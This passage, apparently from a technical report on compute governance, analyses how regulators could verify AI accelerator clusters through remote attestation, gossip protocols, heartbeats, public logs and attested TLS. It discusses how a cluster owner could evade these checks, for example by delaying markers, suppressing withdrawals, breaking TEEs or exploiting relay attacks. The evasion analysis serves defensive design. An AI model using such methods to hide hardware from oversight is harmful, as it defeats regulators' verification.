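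The main choice is how long to accept each marker. If the period is too long, a machine can produce evidence while in a good state and release it after that state has changed, but if it is too short, verifiers will reject genuine evidence from distant machines. Suppose the slowest machine receives each marker ten minutes after the fastest, and a new marker comes out every five minutes. By the rule of thumb in RFC 9334, a verifier would need to accept about two earlier markers as well as the current one.

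For slow connections, the draft suggests giving provers a list of markers in advance, to use in order. The verifier must then track each prover's place on its list. For a large fleet, where that may be impractical, the draft suggests tracking only the newest marker seen from any prover. Each piece of evidence should then identify its prover, which makes it harder to reuse one machine's marker for another.

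Anyone who controls the Bell's signing key can issue markers that look fresh. RFC 9334 also warns that an attacker who delays markers on their way to a verifier, for example with a compromised router, can make it accept evidence from an earlier period as current. The owner of a cluster under inspection could do this, because the owner runs the routers. A regulator who ran the Bell would know when each marker went out, so delaying markers on their way to the chips would only make the chips' evidence look older. The cluster's own machines would not have this protection when they checked one another.

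### A change that nobody notices for 23 hours

Suppose 100,000 machines run Careful Whisper with one-minute rounds, and each entry on a trusted-nodes list is valid for 24 hours. Machine D passes attestation in the morning and changes an hour later.

| Time | Event | D's status on other machines' lists |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | B attests D, which passes | Trusted by B |
| 09:14 | Gossip has carried the entry across the cluster | Trusted |
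| 10:00 | The owner installs unapproved firmware on D | Trusted |
| 10:05 | C meets D and finds it on its list | Trusted |
| 12:00 | D goes offline | Trusted |
| 18:00 | A regulator reads C's list | Trusted |
| 09:00 the next day | The entry expires | Missing |

The regulator gets a correct statement about 09:00 and could easily mistake it for one about 18:00. A policy can include the attestation time, which would show that the entry was nine hours old, but Careful Whisper makes this optional.

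D was online when it met C at 10:05, and a new attestation would have revealed the firmware, but C skipped it because D was already on its list. Careful Whisper reduces the number of attestations by skipping checks like this one, which is also why it can miss firmware like D's.

The protocol removes machines mainly by letting their entries expire. Each machine checks that an entry is still valid before adding it to its list, then monitors the list and removes entries that have expired. After each removal it has to rebuild its Bloom filter, because the filter doesn't support deleting single items. If a machine urgently needs to trust a partner whose entry has expired, it can attest that partner again immediately.

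Kocaoğullar and colleagues describe this expiry as a mechanism to detect machines that no longer meet their criteria. That seems overstated, since entries expire on schedule whether or not anything has changed. Expiry also depends on the reader's clock. If a TEE has to take the time from its host, somebody who controls the host could set the clock back and keep old entries valid.

### Choosing how long an entry lasts

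A machine attested just before it loses its connection stays on the lists for the full validity period. If a machine changes just after its attestation, the change can go unnoticed for just as long. Shortening the validity period therefore reduces both maximum delays.

| Validity | Longest time offline without dropping off the lists | Longest time a change stays hidden | Checks per second if a regulator attests 100,000 machines directly |
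|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 28 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 0.17 |

If changes happen at random times, the average delay before an entry expires is half the figure shown.

Even 28 checks per second would be a light load for a regulator, so the number of checks is unlikely to settle the choice.

Gossip makes very short validity periods awkward. Careful Whisper renews an entry only after the old one has expired, and with one-minute rounds the replacement takes about 14 minutes to spread. If entries are valid for one hour, a healthy machine could be missing from some lists for up to 14 minutes of every hour.

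A regulator can set a stricter age limit on attestation results than the cluster does. Under RFC 9334, the verifier that issues a result can give it an expiry time, but the recipient can stop accepting it sooner. To apply its own limit, the regulator needs a trustworthy date on the result.

### Unknown is a separate answer

Once D's entry expires, D disappears from the lists. A missing entry could also mean that D never attested, that it failed, that its entry has not arrived yet, or that a false positive in a Bloom filter kept the entry from being sent. A regulator with a separate inventory of the chips could tell that D was missing, but not why.

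PADS records distinguish devices that failed a check from devices that missed it, which are marked "unknown". Every scheduled check starts a new record, so a device that was healthy an hour ago but missed the latest check is unknown in the new one. Old good results therefore don't carry over, but a reader who wants to know when a device last passed has to keep the earlier records.

Ambrosin and colleagues argue that treating a silent device as compromised is, in principle, a mistake, because a healthy device may be busy, saving its battery or out of radio range. But a compromised device may also refuse to answer. They consider the case of an infected device that moves away before a check to avoid discovery. They leave the decision to the verifier, which can cautiously treat "unknown" as "compromised". In a large cluster where some machines are always broken, that policy would produce false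 alarms every day.

### Why withdrawing trust is harder than spreading it

Xerox had a similar problem deleting entries from its directories. *Deletion and Death Certificates*, part of an archived draft of the paper by Demers and colleagues, explains that if one server simply deletes its copy, the entry will be "resurrected" when gossip brings back a copy from another server. The remedy is a "death certificate", a timestamped notice that spreads like any other entry and replaces older copies of the deleted item.

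A server that was offline when the notice circulated may return much later with an old copy. Keeping every notice on every server forever would take too much space. *Dormant Death Certificates*, from the same draft, therefore proposes that a few servers keep old notices after the rest have discarded them. If one of these servers receives an old copy, it sends the notice to all servers again. This takes many messages but should rarely be necessary.

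The basic version of Careful Whisper has no death certificates. When an attestation fails, the exchange ends and the machine that found the problem does not notify any others. Suppose A has no entry for D, attests it at 11:00 and finds the unapproved firmware. A then connects to C, which still has the entry from 09:00. Because A has no entry for D, C sends its own. Under the published rules, A would add D to its list if the old entry's criteria were acceptable to A.

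In networks restricted to authorised members, a machine can blacklist another. An extension adds a central denylist, and the key issuer refuses new signing keys to the machines on it. A listed machine is removed only when its current keys expire, and every healthy machine has to contact the issuer regularly to stay in the network.

A dishonest relay is also less likely to be caught suppressing a withdrawal than suppressing a healthy machine's result. A missing result makes the machine look unknown, so somebody may investigate, whereas a missing withdrawal leaves readers with the old entry and nothing unusual to notice. Random gossip offers some protection because the withdrawal can arrive by another route. But a regulator who reads the record from a single gateway has only one route, and the owner of the inspected cluster owns that gateway.

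Expiry works even if a withdrawal never reaches a machine, because an entry lapses unless new good results keep arriving. It would also limit how long machines had to keep death certificates. If every entry lasted 24 hours, a machine could discard a death certificate once the entry it cancelled had expired.

### Heartbeats that treat absence as a warning

*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) treats a device's absence, if long enough, as a sign of possible tampering. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks and is unrelated to the American defence agency. The design assumes that an attacker who wants to open a device and extract its secrets has to switch it off or take it away, typically for several hours to several weeks.

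Each device broadcasts a signed, timestamped "heartbeat" at regular intervals. Its neighbours check the message, log it and pass it on until every device has a copy. At the next attestation, the verifier collects the logs. An attacker who has extracted a device's key can sign new heartbeats, but by then the other devices have logged that device's absence. The method works as long as the attacker has left at least one device untouched, even if the verifier doesn't know which one.

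The longest absence that can escape notice is

heartbeat interval + 2 × largest clock difference + longest network delay

With hourly heartbeats, clocks within a minute of each other and delays of up to a minute, that is 63 minutes. This must be shorter than the quickest physical attack. The devices also need clocks that software cannot change, since malware could otherwise make a late heartbeat appear on time.

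In a simulation with links of only 20 kilobits per second, one set of heartbeats from 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds. With 100,000 accelerators and hourly heartbeats, each machine would have to check about 28 heartbeats per second, which should be easy for a server.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that faults, lost messages and broken links will trigger them, because they prioritize catching every attack. In the most compact version, each device keeps one bit that flips if any other device misses a single heartbeat, and stays flipped until the next collection. One broken server would then raise the alarm for the whole cluster. A regulator would need the full logs, which show which devices were absent and when.

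The design also does not cover attacks that extract keys from a device while it keeps running. It assumes the attacker is an outsider who wants to stay hidden, but an owner can remove a chip openly and say it needs repair.

### Histories that a machine records about itself

A machine that loses only its network connection could keep measuring itself and report later. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, describe such a scheme for small devices. The device measures its memory on a schedule, and each record has three parts:

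M = (t, H(memory), MAC(t, H(memory)))

Here t is the time, H(memory) is a fingerprint of the memory's contents, and the MAC uses a key that only the protected measurement code and the verifier hold. Malware can delete or rearrange the records but cannot forge new ones, so the device can keep them in ordinary memory and untrusted software can send them. Replacing the MACs with signatures would take more computation but would let anyone check a relayed history.

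There are two intervals to choose, one between measurements and one between collections. If D measured itself every hour and a verifier collected the records once a day, a lasting firmware change would appear in the records within an hour and reach the verifier within about 25 hours. On average, the latest record is half a measurement interval old at collection. Malware that arrives and leaves between two measurements does not appear in the records, although measuring at irregular times makes this harder to plan.

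New records eventually overwrite old ones, so the memory must hold enough records to cover the longest expected disconnection. A week of hourly records, at 72 bytes each, would take up about 12 kilobytes. As in DARPA, software must not be able to change the clock. Otherwise, malware might hide its presence with a clean measurement that appeared to come from the right time.

Carpent and colleagues expect a verifier to treat deleted records as a sign of malware. Missing records would be weaker evidence of malware on an accelerator, because a machine that is switched off also records nothing. A complete history could clear a machine that had been running offline, but a gap in the history would still need to be explained.

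### When an accelerator goes silent

Large clusters often lose machines. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one of the more detailed public accounts, reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Forty-seven were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

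At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 hardware interruptions a day. Meta counted interruptions to the training job and did not report how long each machine was offline. If each interruption took an eight-GPU server out of service for a day, about 300 GPUs would be offline at any time. An owner who removed a few dozen chips could hide the removal among ordinary breakdowns, at least for a while.

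Silence has at least four possible explanations, and at first they all look the same: a last good result followed by nothing.

| Explanation | What may happen later | What could help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The machine returns, or a chip with a new identity replaces it | The broken chip, or the manufacturer's repair record |
| Maintenance | The machine returns, perhaps with new firmware | Notice given before the work began |
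| Diversion: the owner has sold or moved the chip | The chip never returns | An inspector cannot find the chip on the site |
| Concealment: the chip is running but the owner blocks its attestations | The chip may return with approved firmware | An inspector finds the chip at work |

A long absence is some evidence of diversion, since most chips under repair come back and a smuggled chip probably won't. But owners also scrap chips that are beyond repair, so even a permanent absence doesn't show diversion if the owner can produce the dead chip.

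## Relays that forge or alter what they pass on

A regulator with an inventory can see that a machine's entry is missing and ask why, but a forged entry leaves no such gap. The relay that supplies it may have forged it or received it from another relay that did.

### What a dishonest relay can do

Ahmadi and colleagues list three attacks on collective attestation that require control of the network but not of any prover. The attacker can delay a request until a machine is ready for inspection, drop every report that shows a failure, or record a good report and replay it later. Nonces, counters and timestamps expose replays if whoever reads the report can check them, but they cannot reveal a report that was dropped.

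A relay cannot change a measurement in signed evidence without breaking the prover's signature. It may be able to forge verdicts, though, depending on who signed them. In the basic version of Careful Whisper, nobody signs the entries, so the reader has to trust the code inside each relay's TEE.

| | Unsigned verdict | Verdict signed by a verifier | Evidence signed by the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
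| Can the relay invent a pass? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it replay an old pass? | Yes | Until the verdict expires | Yes, unless the reader can date it |
| Can it withhold a result? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who else could create a false pass? | Any earlier relay | The verifier | Anyone with the prover's key |

Suppose machine D has unapproved firmware and the only relay between D and the regulator is dishonest. If the relay carries unsigned verdicts, it can falsely tell the regulator that D passed this morning. If it carries evidence, the regulator gets either nothing about D or an old pass. A regulator who insists on recent evidence would list D as unknown and could investigate.

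### The cost of carrying evidence

Evidence takes up much more space than a verdict. *SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme for networks of devices such as self-driving cars, in which one attestation report is 4,096 bytes. That report traces how a car's software handled its GPS data, so it is only a rough guide to the size of accelerator evidence. But a GPU's evidence is probably also a few kilobytes, since it has 64 measurement records and comes with several certificates.

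| What the relays carry | Size per machine | Record for 100,000 machines | What the reader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADS verdicts | 2 bits | 25 kB | One MAC for the whole record |
| Careful Whisper entries, unsigned | 64 bytes | 6.4 MB | The relay's own attestation |
| Careful Whisper entries, signed | 128 bytes | 12.8 MB | One signature per machine |
| Evidence, at the size in SADAN | 4,096 bytes | 410 MB | Signature and measurements for every machine |

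These sizes matter little in a data centre, though they matter a great deal for a battery-powered sensor. A 10-gigabit connection can carry 410 megabytes in a third of a second. If every machine produced new evidence every 72 minutes, as in the Manifold Labs network, each relay would receive less than one megabit per second on average, not counting duplicates.

Checking takes more work. Abera and colleagues use a figure of 849 milliseconds per report, from tests of an earlier vehicle system. At that speed, one processor would need almost 24 hours to check 100,000 reports, and 24 processors would need about an hour, which a regulator could manage. If every relay also checked every report, the cluster would make 10 billion checks, as many as if all the machines attested one another directly. But relays don't need to check the evidence they carry, because the final reader will.

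### A forged list in Careful Whisper

The basic version of Careful Whisper defends against a software adversary that can control the operating system of any machine and every link between machines. Kocaoğullar and colleagues aim to stop this adversary from making any machine trust an unattested one, but they don't try to stop it from discarding messages.

A hardware adversary can get past the TEE, for example through side channels or by causing errors in the chip. Kocaoğullar and colleagues accept that such an adversary could forge a trusted-nodes list that includes malicious machines, and that honest machines would believe the list because trust is transitive. A single compromised relay could therefore vouch for any number of other machines, and honest machines would pass the false entries on.

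### Entries that each machine signs for itself

To limit the damage, Kocaoğullar and colleagues propose an extension in which every entry carries a signature from the machine it describes.

Getting the right keys to every machine is difficult. With MACs, every pair of machines would need its own secret key, or about 5 billion keys for 100,000 machines. With ordinary signatures, every machine would need every other machine's public key, and a machine with a poor connection might be unable to fetch them. The extension therefore uses identity-based signatures, in which anyone can calculate a machine's public key from its name and one master public key. A central key generator publishes the master public key and issues each machine's private key.

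The private keys last for a fixed period, called an epoch. The extension works as follows:

1. Before an epoch begins, machine C sends the generator its ID, the epoch and its certificate. The generator checks the certificate and makes sure that C is not on its denylist. It then sends C a private key for that epoch.
2. When machine B attests C and C passes, B writes a policy, which records the criteria that C met, and sends it to C. C signs the policy and returns the signature.
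3. B calculates C's public key from the master key, C's ID and the epoch. If the signature is valid, B stores it with C's entry.
4. When B passes the entry to machine A, it includes the signature. A makes the same calculation and rejects the entry if the signature is wrong.

In an identity-based scheme, nobody can revoke a machine's key without changing its identity, so the denylist works only because C's identity includes the epoch.

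Kocaoğullar and colleagues suggest that machines with poor connections could collect several keys in advance, but this would weaken the denylist. If epochs lasted a day and C had already collected a week's keys, C could keep signing entries for up to a week after the generator added C to the denylist.

### What the extension protects

The guarantee covers machines that the adversary has not compromised and for which it has no earlier proof of attestation. A compromised relay cannot make anyone trust such a machine, because it cannot produce that machine's signature. An adversary that has an earlier proof can presumably keep presenting it until the entry expires.

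Kocaoğullar and colleagues concede that nothing in the extension can stop a compromised machine from attesting to itself. The adversary has all the machine's keys and can forge its attestation. The signature comes from the machine being attested rather than the one that checked it, so it does not prove that any check took place. An adversary with C's key could give C an entry with any criteria and date.

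The extension still makes large-scale cheating harder. In the basic version, breaking one relay is enough to make a thousand unapproved machines look healthy. With the extension, the adversary has to break into all thousand machines or get their keys some other way.

But regulators often worry about the owner, who may have physical access to both the relays and the provers. An AI company that wanted to hide unapproved firmware on 50 chips could break into only those 50. The extension would protect the entries for the other 99,950 machines, which were true anyway. The case that Kocaoğullar and colleagues concede is therefore the one that matters most to a regulator.

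The key generator is another weakness. It creates every private key, so anyone who controls it could forge an entry for any machine. It also brings back a central authority, when Careful Whisper's main attraction is that it has none. Kocaoğullar and colleagues limit the extension to networks with authorised members and suggest that a consortium of manufacturers or operators could run the generator. A regulator already has to trust the manufacturers' certificates, so having manufacturers run it would add little to the list of trusted parties. If the companies under inspection ran it, they could forge entries themselves, which would defeat the purpose.

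No published experiment tests any of this. The simulation reserves space for signatures, but bases their size on Ed25519, an ordinary signature scheme. It does not run the key generator, time the signature checks or include any machine that forges entries.

### A stolen key in PADS

In an appendix to the PADS paper, Ambrosin and colleagues consider an attacker who physically breaks into one device, takes the shared key and sends completely fake reports.

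Ambrosin and colleagues argue that the damage would still be limited, because devices receive reports by many routes and always keep the lowest value when they merge two records. If honest devices have already spread the news that D is compromised, a forger cannot change D's status back to healthy. The protection depends on which report arrives:

| What honest devices have reported about D | Forged report | Result after merging |
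|---|---|---|
| Compromised (00) | Healthy (10) | Compromised (00) |
| Nothing yet (11) | Healthy (10) | Healthy (10) |
| Healthy (10) | Compromised (00) | Compromised (00) |

In the second row, the forgery succeeds because no true report has arrived. An owner who runs the network could cause this by blocking D's reports. Ambrosin and colleagues also say that hiding a whole group of devices would require breaking into all of them. That seems optimistic, because breaking into one device is enough to reveal the shared key.

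The third row shows that someone with the key could also make healthy machines look compromised, and no later report could correct the error until the next scheduled check. An owner under inspection would have little reason to do this, but a rival or a hostile government might.

SIMPLE+, the protocol that Ahmadi and colleagues analysed formally, has a similar weakness. Its devices share two keys, so an attacker who breaks into any one device can impersonate the whole network. SANA and SALAD avoid this by using separate keys.

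### Asking several relays

A regulator could ask several relays for the same record and compare the answers. This works much better with evidence than with verdicts. If one honest relay supplies valid recent evidence that D has unapproved firmware, the regulator can verify it even if every other relay leaves it out. If the relays supply conflicting unsigned verdicts, the regulator has to decide which relays to believe.

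The usual solution is a vote. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree reliably when f of them may lie or behave arbitrarily, so dishonest members must make up less than a third of the group.

Voting among thousands of machines would take too many messages, so Abera and colleagues use a small jury. When a report fails a machine's check, the machine sends it to the whole network with an accusation. The network then picks a random jury, and each member checks the report and votes. If the accusation proves false, the jury investigates the accuser. In a simulation of 100,000 machines with a jury of 22, a true accusation took 11 seconds to settle and a false one took 19.

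A random jury may happen to contain too many dishonest members. Abera and colleagues show that requiring more votes makes a wrong decision less likely, although a jury then fails to agree more often and the network has to pick another. Their formulas give these approximate chances of a wrong decision for a jury of 22:

| Dishonest share of the network | 15 votes needed | 17 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
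| 10 percent | 0.09 percent | Less than 0.001 percent |
| 20 percent | 6 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 30 percent | 33 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 93 percent | 98 percent |

A higher vote threshold helps greatly when most machines are honest. When half are dishonest, it makes a wrong decision slightly more likely, because honest members rarely gather enough votes and the network keeps picking juries until one has enough dishonest members to force a result.

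### Many false identities

All of these percentages hold only if each machine counts once. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to cast many votes or supply most of the relays that a reader picks at random.

One defence is to make each identity or message harder to create, for example by requiring participants to solve a computational puzzle. That may deter an attacker with a few laptops, but an AI company has more computing power than almost anyone. Some cryptocurrencies give more votes to participants who own more of the currency, which also favours wealthy attackers.

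Abera and colleagues use a defence better suited to attestation, which limits each processor to one identity. To join the jury system, a machine must use its TEE to prove that it runs on a particular processor. Careful Whisper could set a similar limit by using IDs assigned by the chip manufacturers, one of the options Kocaoğullar and colleagues suggest.

This prevents one chip from posing as a thousand, but an owner with 100,000 genuine chips still has 100,000 valid identities.

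### Gossip that tolerates dishonest members

In a large gossip network, a machine usually knows only some of the others and learns about more from its partners. Dishonest machines can exploit this by constantly advertising one another. If they fill a machine's whole list of partners, they control everything it receives. Security researchers call this an eclipse attack and have shown that it can work against Bitcoin.

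Brahms, a protocol from 2008, has several defences against it. Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026), in *AUPE*, describe them as follows:

- Brahms limits how often a machine can advertise itself.
- A machine that receives more advertisements than expected in a round does not update its list.
- The list combines names from advertisements, names that the machine requested from partners, and a sample of all the names it has ever received.

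Repeated advertising does not affect the last of these sources. Each place in the sample uses its own hash function to convert names into numbers, and keeps the name with the lowest number. A name gets the same number however often it is sent.

Later protocols build on Brahms. Basalt fills the whole list with this kind of sample. *RAPTEE* (2022) adds some trusted machines with TEEs, and AUPE has the trusted machines pool their counts of how often each name appears, so that they can choose over-advertised names less often. Mukam and colleagues simulated Brahms, Basalt and AUPE with 10,000 machines. When 26 percent of the machines were dishonest, they took up the following shares of the other machines' lists:

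| Protocol | Dishonest share of partner lists |
|---|---|
| Brahms | 77 percent |
| Basalt | More than 90 percent |
| AUPE without trusted machines | 46 percent |
| AUPE with trusted machines | Close to 26 percent |

If a machine picks one gossip partner per round from a list where 77 percent of the partners are dishonest, it has a 7 percent chance of meeting no honest partner in ten rounds. If 26 percent are dishonest, the chance is about one in 700,000.

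AUPE's advantage over Brahms shrinks as the share of dishonest machines grows. In the paper's detailed results it reaches zero at 40 percent, although according to the abstract the protocol still limits the attack at that share. Mukam and colleagues assume that the attacker has no false identities or physical access, and that trusted machines may crash but never send false information. The trusted machines recognise one another by a shared secret key, so an attacker who extracted it could pose as one of them.

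Even perfect partner selection would only help true messages get through. A machine could still accept a false verdict, so signed evidence would still be necessary.

### A verifier that nobody has to trust

Another approach is to move the checking out of the cluster. In *SCRAPS* (2022), Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues replace the verifier with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. They designed the system for small devices that often sleep or lose their connection.

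The manufacturer publishes the approved software measurements on the blockchain. A prover fetches the identifier of the latest block, measures its own software, signs the identifier and the measurement, and submits them through a relay. A program compares the measurement with the approved ones and records the result, which anyone can look up even while the prover is offline. The relay doesn't have to be honest, because it cannot change a signed submission.

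The prover signs a block identifier in place of a nonce. Nobody can predict the identifier, so the prover must have signed the evidence after that block appeared. The evidence then goes into a later block, which shows that the prover signed it before that later block appeared. A later reader can therefore tell that the prover signed the evidence between the two blocks, without having chosen a nonce or trusting the prover's clock.

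Petzi and colleagues call the program an untrusted verifier because anyone can inspect its code and the evidence it used. But readers still have to trust the blockchain. In the version they built, a fixed group of computers called validators runs the program and agrees on the results, which again works only if fewer than a third of the validators are dishonest. Petzi and colleagues also don't cover physical attacks, so a prover would still pass if an attacker had stolen its signing key.

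The program took 26 milliseconds to handle one attestation, or about 44 minutes for 100,000 machines. Adding validators would not reduce that time, because each one repeats the work. The estimate also excludes the time validators need to agree, and a GPU's evidence is more complicated than the single fingerprint used in these tests. Hourly checks of a very large cluster could therefore be a problem, but daily checks should be manageable.

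### Public logs and witnesses

A public log is simpler than a blockchain. One operator runs it and can only add entries. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single fingerprint covers every entry. Changing any old entry would change this final fingerprint. In a log of 100,000 entries, 17 intermediate fingerprints, or 544 bytes, are enough to prove that a particular entry is included.

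A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers. Readers can discover this by comparing the latest fingerprints by gossip or through witnesses. A witness is an independent party that signs the log's latest fingerprint after checking that the log has only grown since the previous fingerprint. A reader can then refuse any version that lacks signatures from enough witnesses.

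The best-known public logs belong to Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It was partly a response to cases such as DigiNotar, a certificate company whose systems attackers used in 2011 to issue fraudulent certificates for Google and other sites. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have required new certificates to come with signed promises of publication from several logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

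The original specification, RFC 6962 (2013), expected browsers and other clients to gossip about what the logs had shown them, but did not define how. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter proposed three methods in an IETF draft, *Gossiping in CT*:

- Browsers return the logs' promises about a website to that website, which shares them with auditors.
- Browsers and websites exchange the logs' latest signed fingerprints, so that different versions eventually meet.
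- A browser sends what it has seen directly to an auditor that its user trusts.

No major browser adopted the full scheme, and the draft expired in 2018. Privacy was a serious obstacle, because the certificates a browser has seen largely reveal which websites its user has visited.

More centralised checks took the place of gossip. Browsers require promises from more than one log, and Chrome checks a small sample of the promises it receives against Google's knowledge of the logs. Some newer logs also use witnesses. For example, Sigsum, which records signatures on software and other data, lets readers choose which witnesses to trust and how many of them must sign.

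An accelerator cluster would not have the same privacy problem, since attestations don't reveal anyone's browsing. But Certificate Transparency had a big advantage for gossip because its clients belonged to millions of unrelated people, whereas nearly all the potential gossipers in a cluster belong to the company under inspection.

### When one owner runs most of the machines

If the regulator has attested the relay software, a company that owns all the relays still has to break at least one TEE or find a flaw in that software to forge verdicts. It only has to control the network to withhold them.

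If the company can break TEEs cheaply, every defence that counts honest machines inside the cluster fails.

| Defence | If the inspected company controls nearly all the relays |
|---|---|
| Comparing verdicts from several relays | Fails, because the relays can agree on the same false verdict |
| Random juries | Fail, because most jurors belong to the company |
| One identity per processor | Does not help, because the company has enough real processors |
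| Brahms, Basalt and AUPE | Fail, because they need a large honest majority |
| SCRAPS | Can still prevent forged verdicts if outsiders run most of the validators |
| Public log with witnesses | Can still expose conflicting versions if the witnesses are outsiders |

For the last two, the outsiders could be chip manufacturers, other governments or rival companies. They would need access only to the signed evidence that comes out of the cluster, not to the cluster itself.

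Outside validators and witnesses cannot record evidence that the company never sends. They can preserve the evidence they receive and show everyone the same copy, but they cannot tell whether the key that signed it was still inside the chip.

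## Genuine evidence from the wrong machine or from a broken one

A valid signature on a piece of evidence shows that somebody signed it with a genuine attestation key, but not that the signing machine is the one at the other end of the connection or that the key is still inside the chip. Researchers demonstrated failures of both kinds in 2025 and 2026. An honest relay can't fix either, because the misleading evidence passes the same checks as any other evidence.

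### Evidence from another connection

Machines usually protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds remote attestation, so that the client can check the server's software before sending secrets. Some versions use intra-handshake attestation, in which the server produces its evidence during the handshake.

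The evidence has to describe the machine at the other end of the client's connection. Otherwise a client could accept genuine evidence from one machine while encrypting its data for another. This is called a relay attack because the attacker passes on another machine's evidence, and it doesn't need a gossip network.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe a formal analysis of seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a TLS connection. The analysis found that none of the seven prevents relay attacks. It used ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, checks protocols mathematically. Four of the methods put a single item into the evidence: a nonce from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or a value computed early in the handshake. The other three combine these items.

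The property it tested is simple to write down. If a client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and a server produced *e* for a connection with secret *y*, then

x = y

A TLS connection has several secrets, so the property comes in three strengths:

| Level | Secret that must match | What the secret protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret from the key exchange | The keys that both sides derive from it |
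| 2 | The client's handshake key | The client's last handshake message |
| 3 | The client's application key | The data that the client sends afterwards |

Each level implies the ones above it in the table. Level 3 matters most, because the client's data is encrypted with the application key. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) concludes that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 2 at most. The application key doesn't exist yet when the server produces its evidence, so the evidence cannot refer to it.

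### What the attacker needs

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker must first obtain the server's short-lived TLS key, which requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack.

Sardar and colleagues, on the other hand, write that intra-handshake attestation fails "even without physical access". The two descriptions are compatible because some side-channel attacks need only software, and a bug in the server's own code could also leak the key. The September 2026 version of the draft adds the case of keys that an attacker can predict because the machine generated them with poor randomness. It cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could produce such randomness, but acknowledges that this doesn't show a break in any particular attested TLS product.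 Sardar also found an attack that requires no stolen key if the evidence contains only the TLS nonce.

These conditions would be an obstacle for an outsider, but an AI company under inspection has the servers in its own building and controls the software around the TEE, so it would already have much of what the attack requires.

### Who was affected, and what they did

Cocos AI was the first vendor to hear of the flaw. Its platform lets several parties compute on shared data inside TEEs, and versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 were vulnerable.

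| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | The researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | The vendor announces the flaw publicly |
| 23 to 26 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory, and the CVE record follows |
| 9 to 10 July 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, acknowledges the flaw in two of its products |
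| 22 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable implementation goes into the archive |
| 23 July 2026 | The authors of a draft standard for attested TLS withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for its product Contrast |
| 3 to 4 September 2026 | Privasys publishes five advisories and moves two products to attestation after the handshake |

The CVE record came almost six months after the first report and included no complete workaround. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that only reduce the risk, such as updating TEE firmware and setting stricter attestation policies.

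Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding and names Meta's Private Processing as another vulnerable system. Meta built the system for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar notes that an extensive outside security review of the system didn't use formal methods. In April, he listed Meta as relying on the TLS nonce alone. By September, Meta's updated specification combined an attestation nonce with the server's public key, but that combination is also among the seven vulnerable methods.

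The September draft describes both Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable. This may be out of date for Contrast, because OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), from later that month, limits the flaw to older versions. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) gave a critical rating to a flaw in Privasys software that also affects its build for GPU servers.

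The draft lists 14 published advisories, but the number of separate flaws is somewhat lower. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw under different identifiers, and one concerns substituted software images that Contrast's policies fail to detect.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend that developers urgently move to post-handshake attestation. After the client and server finish setting up the connection, the server produces evidence that includes a value derived from the connection's final keys. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, though that does not prove that none exist. He also argues that most users need repeated attestation, so they will need the post-handshake version whether or not they also attest during the handshake.

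A newer IETF draft keeps the older approach, intra-handshake attestation, but changes how it binds evidence to the connection and adds a post-handshake step for later checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding still contains no secret shared by the two ends. They accept that the post-handshake step may stop relay attacks, but if it does, they see no reason to keep the intra-handshake one. Their document is an informational draft, not an IETF standard.

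Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies to headlines suggesting that the whole technology is broken. He agrees with the finding but points out that it concerns one protocol design, and that the hardware and its signatures still work as intended. He recommends attesting each machine first and giving a shared secret only to those that pass. A machine can then use the secret to prove itself later.

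Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way, and his claim that it makes diversion impossible, meaning that a connection meant for one server cannot end at another, seems too strong. Somebody still has to deliver the secret to the machine that produced the evidence, which again requires knowing who is at the other end. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports diversion attacks on an Intel protocol that attests before the handshake.

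In Careful Whisper, machines attest each other after opening an encrypted channel, which is the recommended order. This order helps only if the evidence contains a value derived from that channel's keys.

The harm a relay attack could do to a regulator depends on how the regulator uses the evidence. A regulator who only wants to know a GPU's firmware can file the evidence under the identity in the GPU's certificate, whichever machine delivered it. The danger is greater if the regulator attests one machine and then accepts its trusted-nodes list. After a relay attack, the evidence would describe a sound machine, but the list would come from a different one and could contain any false information about the rest of the cluster.

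### Keys taken from fully updated processors

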